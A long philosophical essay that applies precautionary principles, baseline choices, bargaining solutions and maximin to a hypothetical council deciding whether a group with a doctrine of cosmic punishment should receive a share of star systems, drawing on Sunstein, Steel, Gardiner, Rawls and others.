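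The objection resembles a reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of what they stand to lose if God exists and they don't believe. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe in order to protect themselves and rewards those who follow the evidence. Belief would then be as dangerous as unbelief. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Excluding V might prevent prisons that would have lasted a billion years, but it might also drive V's most devoted teachers into exile, where their followers would start an even crueller sect.

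Sunstein's objection requires some evidence that the remedy is dangerous, such as the contaminated wells, but Manson's does not, because a bare possibility is enough to trigger the catastrophe principle and nobody can rule one out. This makes Manson's objection harder to avoid, though it applies to fewer rules.

A demanding standard of evidence would answer Manson's objection, but Turner and Hartzell argue that it would also stop the principle from applying in the cases it was meant for, since people introduced it to deal with scientific uncertainty. Under a lax standard, Manson's objection still applies, and people will often know too little about causes and effects to say which precaution would work. Turner and Hartzell tried several revisions of the Wingspread wording and found none that made it more precise without making it less plausible. That doesn't prove that no better wording exists,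 but anyone who proposes one has to show that it avoids this problem.

Turner and Hartzell also distinguish four things that "precaution" can mean: not doing the risky thing, making the harm less likely, limiting the harm, and repairing it afterwards. For the council, these might be excluding V, putting a monitor in each of V's star systems, granting V only the 1 percent share, and keeping a fleet ready to free prisoners. A rule that only requires precautions against cruelty doesn't specify which of these to take, and three of them would give V some territory.

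### Requiring a credible threat

Some defenders think critics are attacking a rule that hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replied to Sunstein that most versions of the rule apply only to severe dangers and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The history of regulation gives this some support. For example, officials waited for proof that asbestos damaged people's lungs, and by the time they had it, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

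Randall is right that a rule can work well when one danger is much larger than the other. But the argument about paralysis requires only that each danger be large enough to trigger the rule, not that they be equal. If the council then asks which danger is larger, it is weighing risks, which is what Sunstein thinks it should do.

Another version, from David Resnik, calls for reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. This answers Manson well, because nobody has a serious argument that exiled teachers would found a crueller sect. It helps less with V's prisons and the war because, as Steel points out, a credibility test doesn't prevent contradiction when the remedy's own dangers are credible too. V's doctrine makes the prisons credible, and Finland's experience with Stalin makes a war over a refusal credible. The test would give direction only if one of these dangers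 weren't credible, for instance because V's leaders had disbanded their army and agreed to accept any ruling.

Per Sandin has suggested judging a precaution only against the danger that prompted it. Giving a patient antibiotics before surgery would then count as a precaution against infection, even though antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nobody has a good reason to ignore resistant bacteria when deciding how doctors should prescribe. The council could likewise accurately call exclusion a precaution against cruelty, but the label wouldn't make a war any less likely.

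### Requiring consistency

Steel agrees that a precautionary rule must not recommend against its own remedy, and he makes this a condition of using the rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision-makers first choose a safety target and treat failure to meet it as the harm. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence at which the rule doesn't also recommend against the remedy. Steel calls this requirement *consistency*. If several precautions meet it, decision-makers choose the least costly one, which he calls *efficiency*. Consistency and efficiency together make up *proportionality*.

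Climate change is an example. According to Manson's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel's book reasons that warming could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. If the warming is a catastrophe and the tax isn't, a rule against plausible catastrophes recommends the tax and gives no reason against it.

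The same procedure could give the council a verdict, but that verdict would guard against the better-documented danger, which may not be the worse one. Suppose the council wants to avoid any catastrophe and will act on any plausible evidence. The rule then condemns both exclusion and inclusion, so the council has to raise its standard of evidence. If V's holders have published their doctrine in detail and nobody has threatened war, then at some higher standard only the evidence of cruelty counts, and the rule recommends exclusion. If they are openly buying weapons but seem to have lost interest in punishment, the rule recommends giving them a share. V's holders could also improve their chances of getting a share by buying more weapons.

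The council could get a consistent rule more easily by choosing a narrower target. "No prisons for V in space" leads to exclusion, and "no war over a refusal" leads to inclusion. Manson's main objection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for people's health with one for the economy. The council would similarly have to compare torture with war.

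Efficiency runs into a similar problem. If the target is to avoid a war, both the small and the full share meet it, so the council should choose the one that sacrifices less value. But the small share is 40 units worse than the full share on the theory that values flourishing, and 40 units better on the suffering-focused theory. The council can't tell which share sacrifices less until it has decided how much weight to give each theory.

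### A different charge of incoherence

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) defends the principle against the philosopher Martin Peterson, not Sunstein. Peterson published a proof in 2006 that precautionary rules conflict with other principles of rational choice, even if they don't forbid their own remedies.

Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution. According to his version of the principle, when two acts risk equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to cause one, unless the chances are negligible. He combined this with three other conditions:

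- People can rank all the acts without contradicting themselves.
- They never prefer an act to another whose outcomes are at least as good whatever happens.
- If a mediocre outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all of these together.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but rejects its premises. Peterson assumes that decision-makers can list every possible outcome, but many people think precaution matters most when they can't. The condition about exact compensation also contradicts the idea behind precaution, that some outcomes are too bad for any ordinary benefit to make up for them.

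His other objection is that Peterson's rule ranks acts only by their most likely fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem imagines two ways of repairing a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, with illustrative numbers added to his example, that the first method has a 10 percent chance of killing the repair team in one kind of accident, and that the second could kill them in any of five kinds of accident, each with a 4 percent chance. Peterson's rule selects the second method because 4 is less than 10, but no sensible advocate of precaution would want that choice, since the second method's total chance of killing the team is 20 percent.

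These objections defeat the proof, but Boyer-Kassem doesn't claim to have shown that the principle is coherent, and he doesn't defend any particular version of it. The council therefore can't use his argument to decide whether to include V. Even Peterson's rule applies only when the fatal outcomes are equally bad, and the council's members don't agree on whether a war is as bad as V's prisons. The idea that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe doesn't help either, because the alternative is another catastrophe.

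Peterson had earlier proposed a more modest rule, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It removes any option with some chance of an outcome below a fixed floor, and another rule then chooses among the rest. In the council's table, a floor of -55 removes both shares, which score -60 and -100 on the suffering-focused theory, and leaves exclusion. A floor of -45 removes every option, and a floor of -110 removes none.

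The flourishing theory has no effect on these results, but only because of where its zero is. Only the gaps within a column matter, so we could subtract 100 from every figure in the flourishing column. Exclusion would then score -80, and the floor of -55 would rule out exclusion as well as both shares.

### Weighing the dangers instead

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes giving worse outcomes extra weight while still counting better ones. She argues that policymakers should do this on behalf of future people because nobody knows how much risk those people would accept.

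In her example, a permissive climate policy gives future people a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth -10,000 to them and otherwise leaves them with 500. A strict policy lowers the chance of disaster to 1 percent but otherwise leaves them with 0. The permissive policy has the higher average value, at -25 compared with -100. But if policymakers give the worse half of the possible outcomes nearly five times as much weight as the better half, the strict policy ranks higher.

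Buchak's method gives a clear answer here because both policies risk the same disaster and one of them makes it less likely. But exclusion and inclusion risk different disasters, so the council could use her method only if it had probabilities for both and a single scale for measuring them, which her weights don't supply. Stephen Gardiner's version of the principle needs less information because it applies maximin under strict conditions. Sunstein also came to support a limited use of maximin.

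### A check for any proposed rule

Anyone can test a precautionary rule before relying on it. The first step is to write the rule down, including what counts as harm and how much evidence is enough. The second is to apply it to its own remedy and every other option, using the same standard of evidence, and see which options remain. The table does this for four rules the council might consider, assuming that a share of either size would prevent a war over a refusal.

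| Rule | Exclude V | Small share | Full share | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose nothing that could plausibly cause a catastrophe | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | No option |
| Don't use uncertainty as an excuse for delay | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Every option |
| Choose nothing that could plausibly give V prisons in space | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Exclusion |
| Choose nothing that could plausibly start a war over a refusal | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Either share |

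A rule that leaves no option or every option gives no direction. The rules about prisons and war both pass this check, but they recommend opposite choices on the same evidence because each counts only one of the catastrophes as harm. If a proposed rule passes, the council should add the catastrophes it omits and run the check again. A rule against plausible catastrophes would still recommend the carbon tax, as long as the tax would not itself cause a catastrophe. In the case of V, adding the war to the rule about prisons leaves the council no option.

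## Choosing what exclusion and inclusion are compared with

Which ruling feels cautious depends partly on who seems to own the stars already, so a council member might try to break the tie by settling ownership first. The council would then know whether refusing V a share takes something away or only withholds a gain. To do this it needs a *baseline*, the situation with which an option is compared to tell whether it causes a loss or a gain.

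Ordinary precaution has a baseline. To decide whether a company can sell a new drug, a regulator compares patients who take it with similar patients who don't. If the drug damages the liver of one patient in a thousand, that damage counts as a loss, and the company must show that the benefits outweigh it. If the regulator refuses, patients continue with their existing treatments, and anyone the drug would have cured is counted as missing a gain. Dying while waiting for approval is as bad as dying from the drug, but everyone can tell what refusing the drug would leave in place.

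The star systems are different because nobody lives in them, so there is no earlier allocation that a refusal could restore. Adjourning might not preserve the present situation either, since it could set off a race for territory. The council therefore has to choose a baseline, and anyone who dislikes the result can question that choice.

### What space law settles

The council might hope to find a baseline in existing law. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, bars nations from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The treaty also leaves all states free to explore and use space, and makes this "the province of all mankind", according to *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs.

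Article II therefore rules out one baseline, in which a state comes to own a star system by getting there first and staying. Read literally, the article may even forbid the council's own project, at least if states are to own the shares. If it does, the council would have to amend the article.

The treaty doesn't settle whether space belongs to nobody or to everybody. If it belongs to nobody, a settler takes nothing from anyone, but if all of humanity owns it jointly, every settler takes something from everyone else and perhaps owes them something in return. The Moon Agreement, which states negotiated about a decade later, leaned towards joint ownership. As Common Wealth's *Star Wars* recounts, it calls the Moon the "heritage of all mankind", but few states have ratified it.

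The treaty also doesn't clearly settle who owns extracted resources. The International Institute of Space Law's *Space Resources* finds an apparent consensus that extraction is lawful, and cites national laws in the United States and Luxembourg, among others, as evidence. That consensus looks less firm inside the UN working group on space resources. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that in October 2025 the group's members had still not agreed on a sentence stating that extraction isn't inherently a form of national appropriation. The group published a tidier draft in September 2026, but the draft's principles are non-binding and states are still negotiating them. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the group planned six meetings before the UN's legal subcommittee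 on space convenes in April 2027.

This dispute concerns lunar ice and asteroid metals, but it would matter a great deal for star systems. If extraction isn't appropriation, Article II would allow a group to mine away an entire planet without claiming to own it. Two groups might also want the same planet. The European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* considers two companies that want to mine the same site, and finds that the treaty's principles help but don't clearly determine how to resolve the conflict.

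None of these rules concerns the ultimate aims that resources may serve. States must use celestial bodies peacefully, but a prison could meet that requirement. The law leaves V's claim about as open as anyone else's, so the council has to assess possible baselines on their merits.

### Four possible baselines

The simplest baseline is *untouched space*, which is how things stand today. Nobody has any star systems yet, so by this baseline V's holders lose nothing when the council refuses them a share, and exclusion looks harmless apart from the war. This baseline has the advantage that nobody needs to forecast it.

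But using an unsettled cosmos as the baseline makes all settlers look like takers, not just V's. Compared with that baseline, which scores zero, all three options are gains on the theory that values flourishing and losses of between 50 and 100 units on the suffering-focused theory. A rule against causing losses would then forbid anyone from settling space. Untouched space is the natural baseline for people who think an empty galaxy is harmless, or beautiful as it is, but it puts people who think an empty galaxy is a tragic waste at a disadvantage, because the waste doesn't count as a loss.

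Another possible baseline is *equal shares per person*. V's holders are a tenth of humanity, so they would start with a tenth of the stars. The full share would only give them what was already theirs, the small share would take away nine-tenths of it, and exclusion would take away all of it. This baseline is attractive when nobody has done anything to earn the resources, and it gives no advantage to groups with large armies.

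However, a head count includes only the people alive at the time. V's future prisoners would have no shares to defend themselves with, and neither would animals. A group could also enlarge its claim by having many children before the count. More fundamentally, equal shares suit moral views on which treating people fairly as owners matters most. On a suffering-focused view, the owners' actions are what matter, and nobody can have a prior right to the resources for a billion years of torture.

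*Shares by present power* would compare each option with what each group could seize and hold today. *Is Space the New Wild West of the 21st Century* (2024) describes the danger of a rush on space resources by states with the technology to exploit them. Suppose that V's holders control only 1 percent of the world's rockets and weapons. Giving them the small share would leave them with what they could already hold, while giving them the full share would take territory from their better-armed neighbours. Excluding them would take away their 1 percent.

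The argument for using present power as the baseline is that a treaty may not last if it gives strong groups much less than they could take by force. But Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that unfairness in a starting position tends to carry through the bargaining into the result. The history of space law suggests who would lose. Badreddine (2025) argues that current debates about space mining have moved far from the agenda that newly decolonised states once proposed. Those states had no rockets, so a baseline of present power would have given them almost nothing. Such a baseline also favours whatever aims the powerful have, and it gives every group a reason to arm itself before the negotiations.

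Using either equal shares or present power as the baseline raises another problem. In the example, equal shares are the same as the full share, and present power is the same as the small one. The two theories rank the council's three options in opposite orders, so any change that is better according to one is worse according to the other. If the council may not make things worse than the baseline according to either theory, it has to stay at the baseline, so choosing either baseline would amount to choosing the treaty.

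The remaining candidate is *what would happen without agreement*. If the council broke up, the result might be worse than every option in the table on both theories, in which case a treaty could improve on it for everyone. A group would count as losing only if the treaty left it worse off than no treaty. This baseline also has a practical advantage, because people who would do better without the treaty have a reason to walk out.

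This comparison requires predicting what would happen, though, and the prediction depends partly on who has the most weapons, so it favors groups that would do well in a scramble. A group can also deliberately make the predicted outcome worse. In Forethought's example, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. Bob may think the threat makes the world worse whether or not he gives in.

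The philosopher David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tries to prevent this by leaving out of the starting position any advantage that people gain by making others worse off. The council could likewise ignore V's new missiles when it sets the baseline. But the missiles would still exist, so V's holders might reject a treaty even if it left them better off than that baseline.

### Bargaining from a disagreement point

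Bargaining theorists call the outcome of failed negotiations the *disagreement point*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the idea to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as if they were people negotiating over what to do. We can picture each theory's delegate trying to get the best result the theory allows.

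The disagreement point limits which agreements are possible, because a delegate will reject any proposal that is worse for them than no agreement. It also determines who has the stronger position, because a delegate who has little to gain from an agreement can hold out for better terms.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that it is unclear what the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, should be when the bargainers are theories. Someone who is unsure which theory is right has no record of such a failure to consult. One suggestion is to use the lowest score that any available option gets on each theory, even though no single option may score that low on all of them. Another is to imagine a lottery that picks one theory to follow, with each theory's chance of winning equal to the person's confidence in it. A third is to use the outcome of doing nothing.

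Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a different disagreement point, in which each theory controls a share of the person's budget proportional to the person's confidence in it. In their example, Jane is equally confident in a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes all births. If the theories' delegates did not agree, half of her money would go to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the effects would cancel out. In the paper's illustrative numbers, that result is worth 0 on both theories, while giving everything to a malaria-net charity is worth 3 on both. The delegates would therefore agree on the nets, although neither theory ranks them first.

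The council has one advantage over Alice or Jane. If V's holders and their neighbours can't agree on a treaty, there will be a real outcome, which the council can try to forecast and score on both theories. It then needs a rule for using those scores to choose a treaty.

Gauthier's rule starts with each bargainer claiming the best outcome they could hope for. They can't all have it, so they make concessions. Gauthier measures a concession as a fraction of what the bargainer stood to gain:

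**relative concession = (best − received) ÷ (best − baseline)**

A bargainer who gets their best outcome has conceded 0, and one who ends up no better off than without an agreement has conceded 1. The rule of *minimax relative concession* picks the option whose largest concession is smallest. With two bargainers, it matches a solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. It covers only part of justice because, as *Bargaining for Justice* (Hardin 2009) notes, it divides the gains from cooperation and leaves alone whatever people could have had by themselves.

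The fraction is useful for the council because the units cancel. If we doubled every suffering-focused score, including the baseline, the top and bottom of the fraction would both double and the result would stay the same. Adding the same amount to each of these scores wouldn't change the result either. The council therefore needs only a baseline, not an exchange rate between units of flourishing and units of suffering.

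### Three forecasts and three treaties

Suppose the council's advisers disagree about what would happen without a treaty, and produce three forecasts:

- **A scramble.** Groups fight over territory, and V's holders seize a good deal of it. This scores -20 on flourishing and -130 on the suffering-focused theory.
- **A conquest by V.** V's holders overrun many star systems and fill them with prisons, while other cultures survive about as well as they would under exclusion. This scores 20 and -450.
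- **A ruinous war.** Most of Earth's cultures perish, which is far worse for flourishing than never settling space, but few people remain alive to suffer. This scores -700 and -60.

The full share gives the best score on flourishing, 100, and exclusion gives the best score on the suffering-focused theory, −50. Compared with a scramble, the most the delegate for flourishing can gain is 100 − (−20) = 120, and the most the suffering-focused delegate can gain is −50 − (−130) = 80. The small share gives the delegate for flourishing 60 instead of 100, a concession of 40 ÷ 120, or about 0.33. It gives the suffering-focused delegate −60 instead of −50, a concession of 10 ÷ 80, or 0.125. The larger concession is about 0.33.

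The table shows the same calculation for every option and forecast. Each cell gives the concession on flourishing, then the concession on the suffering-focused theory.

| Without a treaty | Exclude V | Small share | Full share | Smallest largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble (-20, -130) | 80/120 = 0.67; 0 | 40/120 = 0.33; 10/80 = 0.125 | 0; 50/80 = 0.625 | Small share, 0.33 |
| Conquest by V (20, -450) | 80/80 = 1; 0 | 40/80 = 0.5; 10/400 = 0.025 | 0; 50/400 = 0.125 | Full share, 0.125 |
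| Ruinous war (-700, -60) | 80/800 = 0.1; 0 | 40/800 = 0.05; 10/10 = 1 | 0; 50/10 = 5 | Exclusion, 0.1 |

The options and their scores are the same in every row, yet each forecast leads to a different treaty.

The concession of 5 in the last row suggests an error. On the suffering-focused theory, the full share scores -100 and a ruinous war only -60, so that theory's delegate would choose the war over the full share. *Morals by Agreement (Part 2)* (2010), a blog post on Gauthier's book, explains that bargainers may claim only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the starting position. The delegate for flourishing therefore can't claim the full share's 100, and the best remaining claim is the small share's 60. Exclusion is then a concession of 40 out of a possible 760, or about 0.05. Exclusion still wins, because the small share is a concession of 1 for the suffering-focused delegate,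 who would be no better off with it than in the war.

The theory that fares worse without an agreement gives up more. If the alternative to a treaty is V's conquest, the suffering-focused delegate has 400 units to gain from a treaty, and losing 50 of them seems minor, so this delegate gets the worst of the three options. If the alternative is a ruinous war, the delegate for flourishing has 800 units to gain, and losing 80 of them seems minor, so V gets nothing.

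This makes sense as a description of bargaining, since desperate people accept bad terms, but it is much less appealing as moral advice. The rule gives V more territory the worse V's prisons would be without a treaty. V's leaders could therefore get the full share by making a conquest more likely, and a rival group could get V excluded by threatening to destroy everyone's libraries and temples if V receives any territory.

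Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which multiplies the theories' gains over the disagreement point, giving more weight to theories in which the person has more confidence. If the person has equal confidence in both theories and the alternative is a scramble, the products are 40 × 80 = 3,200 for exclusion, 80 × 70 = 5,600 for the small share, and 120 × 30 = 3,600 for the full share. The small share has the highest product, and this method picks the same treaty as Gauthier's for all three forecasts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of the main alternative, which averages an option's scores across theories according to the person's confidence in each.

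The forecast doesn't have to be exact. If failure to agree would score -20 on flourishing, Gauthier's rule picks the small share for any suffering-focused score from -100 down to just above -200, and the full share for any score below -200. Advisers can therefore agree on the treaty even if they disagree about whether a scramble would score -120 or -180, but not if they disagree about whether V would conquer its neighbours.

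### Working without a single baseline

A sceptic could say that the council should ignore baselines, because anyone who can choose the baseline can get whichever treaty they like. A good reply is that the council can compare the options directly with one another. Moving from exclusion to the small share adds 40 units of flourishing and makes the outcome 10 units worse on the suffering-focused theory, regardless of who owned the stars to begin with. Regret works this way, since it measures how far each option falls short of the best one available.

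Direct comparison has two drawbacks. The units no longer cancel, so the council needs an exchange rate to decide whether 40 units of flourishing outweigh 10 units of suffering. The council can also recommend a treaty that somebody considers worse than no treaty. For example, the suffering-focused delegate would prefer a ruinous war to the full share, but direct comparison doesn't show this because war isn't one of the options.

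The council could avoid the exchange rate by using the options' lowest score on each theory as the baseline, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest. In the example, these scores are 20 and -100. The largest concession under the small share is then 0.5, while exclusion and the full share each require one delegate to concede everything, so the small share wins.

But this makes the result depend on which options people put forward. Suppose someone proposes giving V half of all the star systems, which scores 90 on flourishing and -450 on the suffering-focused theory. Both delegates prefer the full share to this proposal, so it cannot win. Yet it lowers the baseline to 20 and -450, the same scores as a conquest by V, and the full share now wins. V's holders could therefore secure the full share of a tenth by proposing that they get half.

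Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same difficulty in an example where Abdullah is choosing between four grant applications. One of them proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals in the hope of learning about migraine. It isn't a serious contender, and its presence shouldn't affect how he chooses among the others. They suggest leaving out of the baseline any option that is worse than another on some theory and better on none. This rule would leave out the proposal to give V half of everything. But if the proposal scored 101 on flourishing instead of 90, the council could no longer leave it out, and the full share would win again.

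The council could instead calculate the result under several baselines and publish them all. In the example, a baseline of untouched space leads to no treaty, because every option is a loss on the suffering-focused theory. A baseline of equal shares leads to the full share. The small share wins if the baseline is present power, with V at 1 percent, or the lowest scores. It also wins if the disagreement point is a lottery that gives each theory an equal chance of dictating the choice. The forecasts give three different answers. Members can then see whether they disagree about a forecast, which better evidence might change, or about who has a claim to the stars.

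This leaves the council without a single answer. The small share ranks first more often than the other options, but members shouldn't treat the baselines as votes, since some are much easier to defend than others and anyone can invent more. Whoever draws up the list can still influence the outcome, for instance by including five slightly different forecasts of a conquest by V and only one of a ruinous war.

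## Testing whether the conditions for maximin hold

Every baseline the council tried required either a view about who owns the stars or a forecast of what would happen without a treaty. *Maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires neither. It also works without probabilities, so it appeals to people who fear a catastrophe but can't say how likely it is.

In the council's table, the worst figure is -50 for excluding V, -60 for the small share and -100 for the full share. Excluding V is therefore the maximin choice.

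### Why the gloomier theory decides

All three of those figures come from the suffering-focused column. The lowest score in the flourishing column is 20, so nothing in that column affects the result. Maximin would still exclude V if V's culture turned out to be a thousand times more valuable than expected, raising the score for the full share from 100 to 100,000. It would also exclude V if refusal did so much damage that exclusion scored -49 on flourishing instead of 20.

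The suffering-focused theory determines the choice only because its scores are lower. As with Peterson's floor, that depends on where each theory's zero is. The table shows how the worst cases change when we subtract the same amount from every flourishing score.

| Subtracted from each flourishing score | Exclude V | Small share | Full share | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -50 | -60 | -100 | Exclusion |
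| 100 | -80 | -60 | -100 | Small share |
| 200 | -180 | -140 | -100 | Full share |

The council needs a reason to think that the scores on the two theories are comparable before it can trust any of these results. Minimax regret raises the same problem. From here on, the zeros stay where they were.

Maximin can give strange results even when nobody doubts the scale. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. The plane might crash, and dying is worse than having a dull job, so maximin favours the dull job however unlikely a crash is, just as it would always rule out crossing a street.

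Harsanyi thinks it is irrational to let a decision depend entirely on an unlikely misfortune, regardless of its probability. He would instead choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when expected utility would have led to the same decision or one nearly as good.

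Another of his examples is closer to the council's problem. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. A rule that always gives priority to the worst-off person gives the drug to the cancer patient, regardless of how much good it would do each of them. Maximin applies the same kind of rule to the council's two theories. The small share would add 40 units on the flourishing theory and subtract 10 on the suffering-focused one, but maximin's verdict depends only on the loss of 10.

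### Rawls's conditions

Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for his principles of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He argued that they would choose rules that made even the worst position tolerable, much as they would if an enemy were going to assign their places.

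But Rawls didn't recommend maximin for ordinary decisions. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) gives an example of how it goes wrong. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always selects the second option, because 1/*n* is more than 0. If *n* is 1,000, this means giving up a chance at 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001, and the choice gets worse as *n* grows.

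Rawls therefore accepts the rule only in unusual situations, which have three features that he adapted from the economist William Fellner:

- **Unreliable probabilities.** Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- **Little care for gains.** The person choosing cares very little, if at all, about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- **Unacceptable alternatives.** The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that a person could hardly accept.

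The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a very high degree. Rawls thought they did for the people in his thought experiment. Those people know nothing about their chances, his principles guarantee them basic liberties and a decent income, and some other principles might permit serfdom.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to build a precautionary principle. As Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Gardiner begins with a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely these outcomes are, the second option is clearly better, because an extra $50 isn't worth an unknown risk of being shot. Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the threats must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could change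 the decision by inventing a worse disaster.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and his main practical example is climate change. He thinks that people who disagree about climate policy could all accept his principle, and that their real disagreement is about whether its conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that one rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and argues that a handful of navigation practices match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does. His conditions still give the council something definite to check.

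### What the council knows about the probabilities

The council can judge how likely war is after a refusal by counting V's weapons, talking to V's leaders, and studying how other groups reacted when refused territory. It can judge how likely the prisons are by finding out how many of V's holders read the doctrine literally. This evidence won't produce exact figures, but it might support a range for each danger. Suppose the chance of war after a refusal is between 5 and 40 percent, and the chance of large-scale prisons if V gets a share is between 10 and 60 percent.

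Sunstein calls this *bounded uncertainty*, and a range can sometimes settle a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it, even if it can't say where in that range the benefits will fall. Suppose that, for the council, either disaster would be a loss of 100 units on some common scale. Refusing V then has an expected loss of 5 to 40 units, and including V has an expected loss of 10 to 60. These ranges overlap, so they don't settle the decision. But if V disbanded most of its army and the chance of war fell below 10 percent, refusing V would have the smaller expected loss at every point in both ranges. Under maximin, this change would make no difference, because a war would still be possible.

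The council's uncertainty about morality is harder to put into numbers. It has no record of how often suffering-focused theories have turned out to be correct, and it isn't clear what such a record would look like. Treating the two theories as equally likely wouldn't solve this, because, as Sunstein points out, when people know nothing about the probabilities, assuming they are equal is as arbitrary as any other assumption. The condition about unreliable probabilities is therefore more plausible for the choice between theories than for the chance of war, but it still doesn't hold completely. Few members would say that the suffering-focused theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, or that it is 99.9999 percent certain.

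This affects how seriously the council should take an objection from the economist Richard Musgrave. In 1974, he argued that people would choose maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk, because anyone less averse would accept a slightly lower minimum for much larger gains. Sunstein illustrates the objection with a choice between two options. The first almost certainly brings great wealth and wellbeing, but has a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60 percent chance of something very bad and a 40 percent chance of something just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second, which hardly anyone would want.

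Sunstein thinks the objection fails when the probabilities really are unknown. We can call people infinitely averse to risk only if we know they refused good odds. Someone who won't bet on drawing a blue ball from an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportions hasn't refused odds known to be good.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, would reply that people always have probabilities in mind, since we can infer those probabilities from people's choices. Sunstein answers that we could do the same for his two Labradors, which also make choices about cars and strangers. The dogs' choices show what they expect, but not whether they have good grounds for expecting it.

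This is a convincing defence of maximin under complete uncertainty. But Sunstein concedes that a version of Musgrave's objection works when the uncertainty is bounded. If a terrible outcome has a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, a person who gives up everything to avoid it is refusing odds they know to be good. The council's ranges are much wider, so exclusion wouldn't be absurdly timid, but the council can't defend exclusion by claiming to know nothing about the probabilities.

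### Who would miss the gains

If the council follows maximin, it gives up whatever the small or full share would have added. Whether that matters depends partly on whether people's values are easily satisfied or linear.

Someone with easily satisfied values can have almost everything they want while V gets nothing, as long as refusing V a share doesn't lead to a war nearby. But if V's holders have linear aims, they care a great deal about the difference between getting 1 percent and getting 10 percent.

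The condition can also fail when V's values are easily satisfied. If V's holders need only one world for their temples, the first 1 percent gives them nearly everything they want and the next 9 percent adds very little. For them, the condition supports stopping at 1 percent but doesn't support exclusion. If the council included them, it would still have to worry about their doctrine of punishment, which isn't easily satisfied.

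On the flourishing theory, the gains are large in either case. Exclusion leaves 20 units out of a possible 100, and even the small share would add 40 units.

A critic might say that the condition makes maximin trivial, because people don't need a theory to know that they should pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe. Sunstein thinks this is a fair criticism, since real precautions usually cost much more. Gardiner argued that climate change satisfies the condition because the world could manage the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein replies that removing the worst climate risks immediately would make energy far more expensive and probably push many people into poverty. He also notes that Gardiner's other example, genetically modified crops, now looks badly out of date. Those crops might have provided cheap food for very poor people, who would have cared a great deal about losing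 it.

Buchak poses a dilemma that leaves maximin of little help to the council. If maximin applies only when the other gains don't matter, it has no bearing on most policy decisions, because the gains usually do matter. If it applies even when they matter, following it means ignoring something important.

The economist Jonathan Aldred has suggested another reading of the condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people can reasonably disregard gains when no gain could outweigh the bad outcome. Many people would say that no gain could outweigh a billion years of torture. But people could still be tortured under exclusion, and some of the suffering behind its score of -50 may be just as impossible to outweigh.

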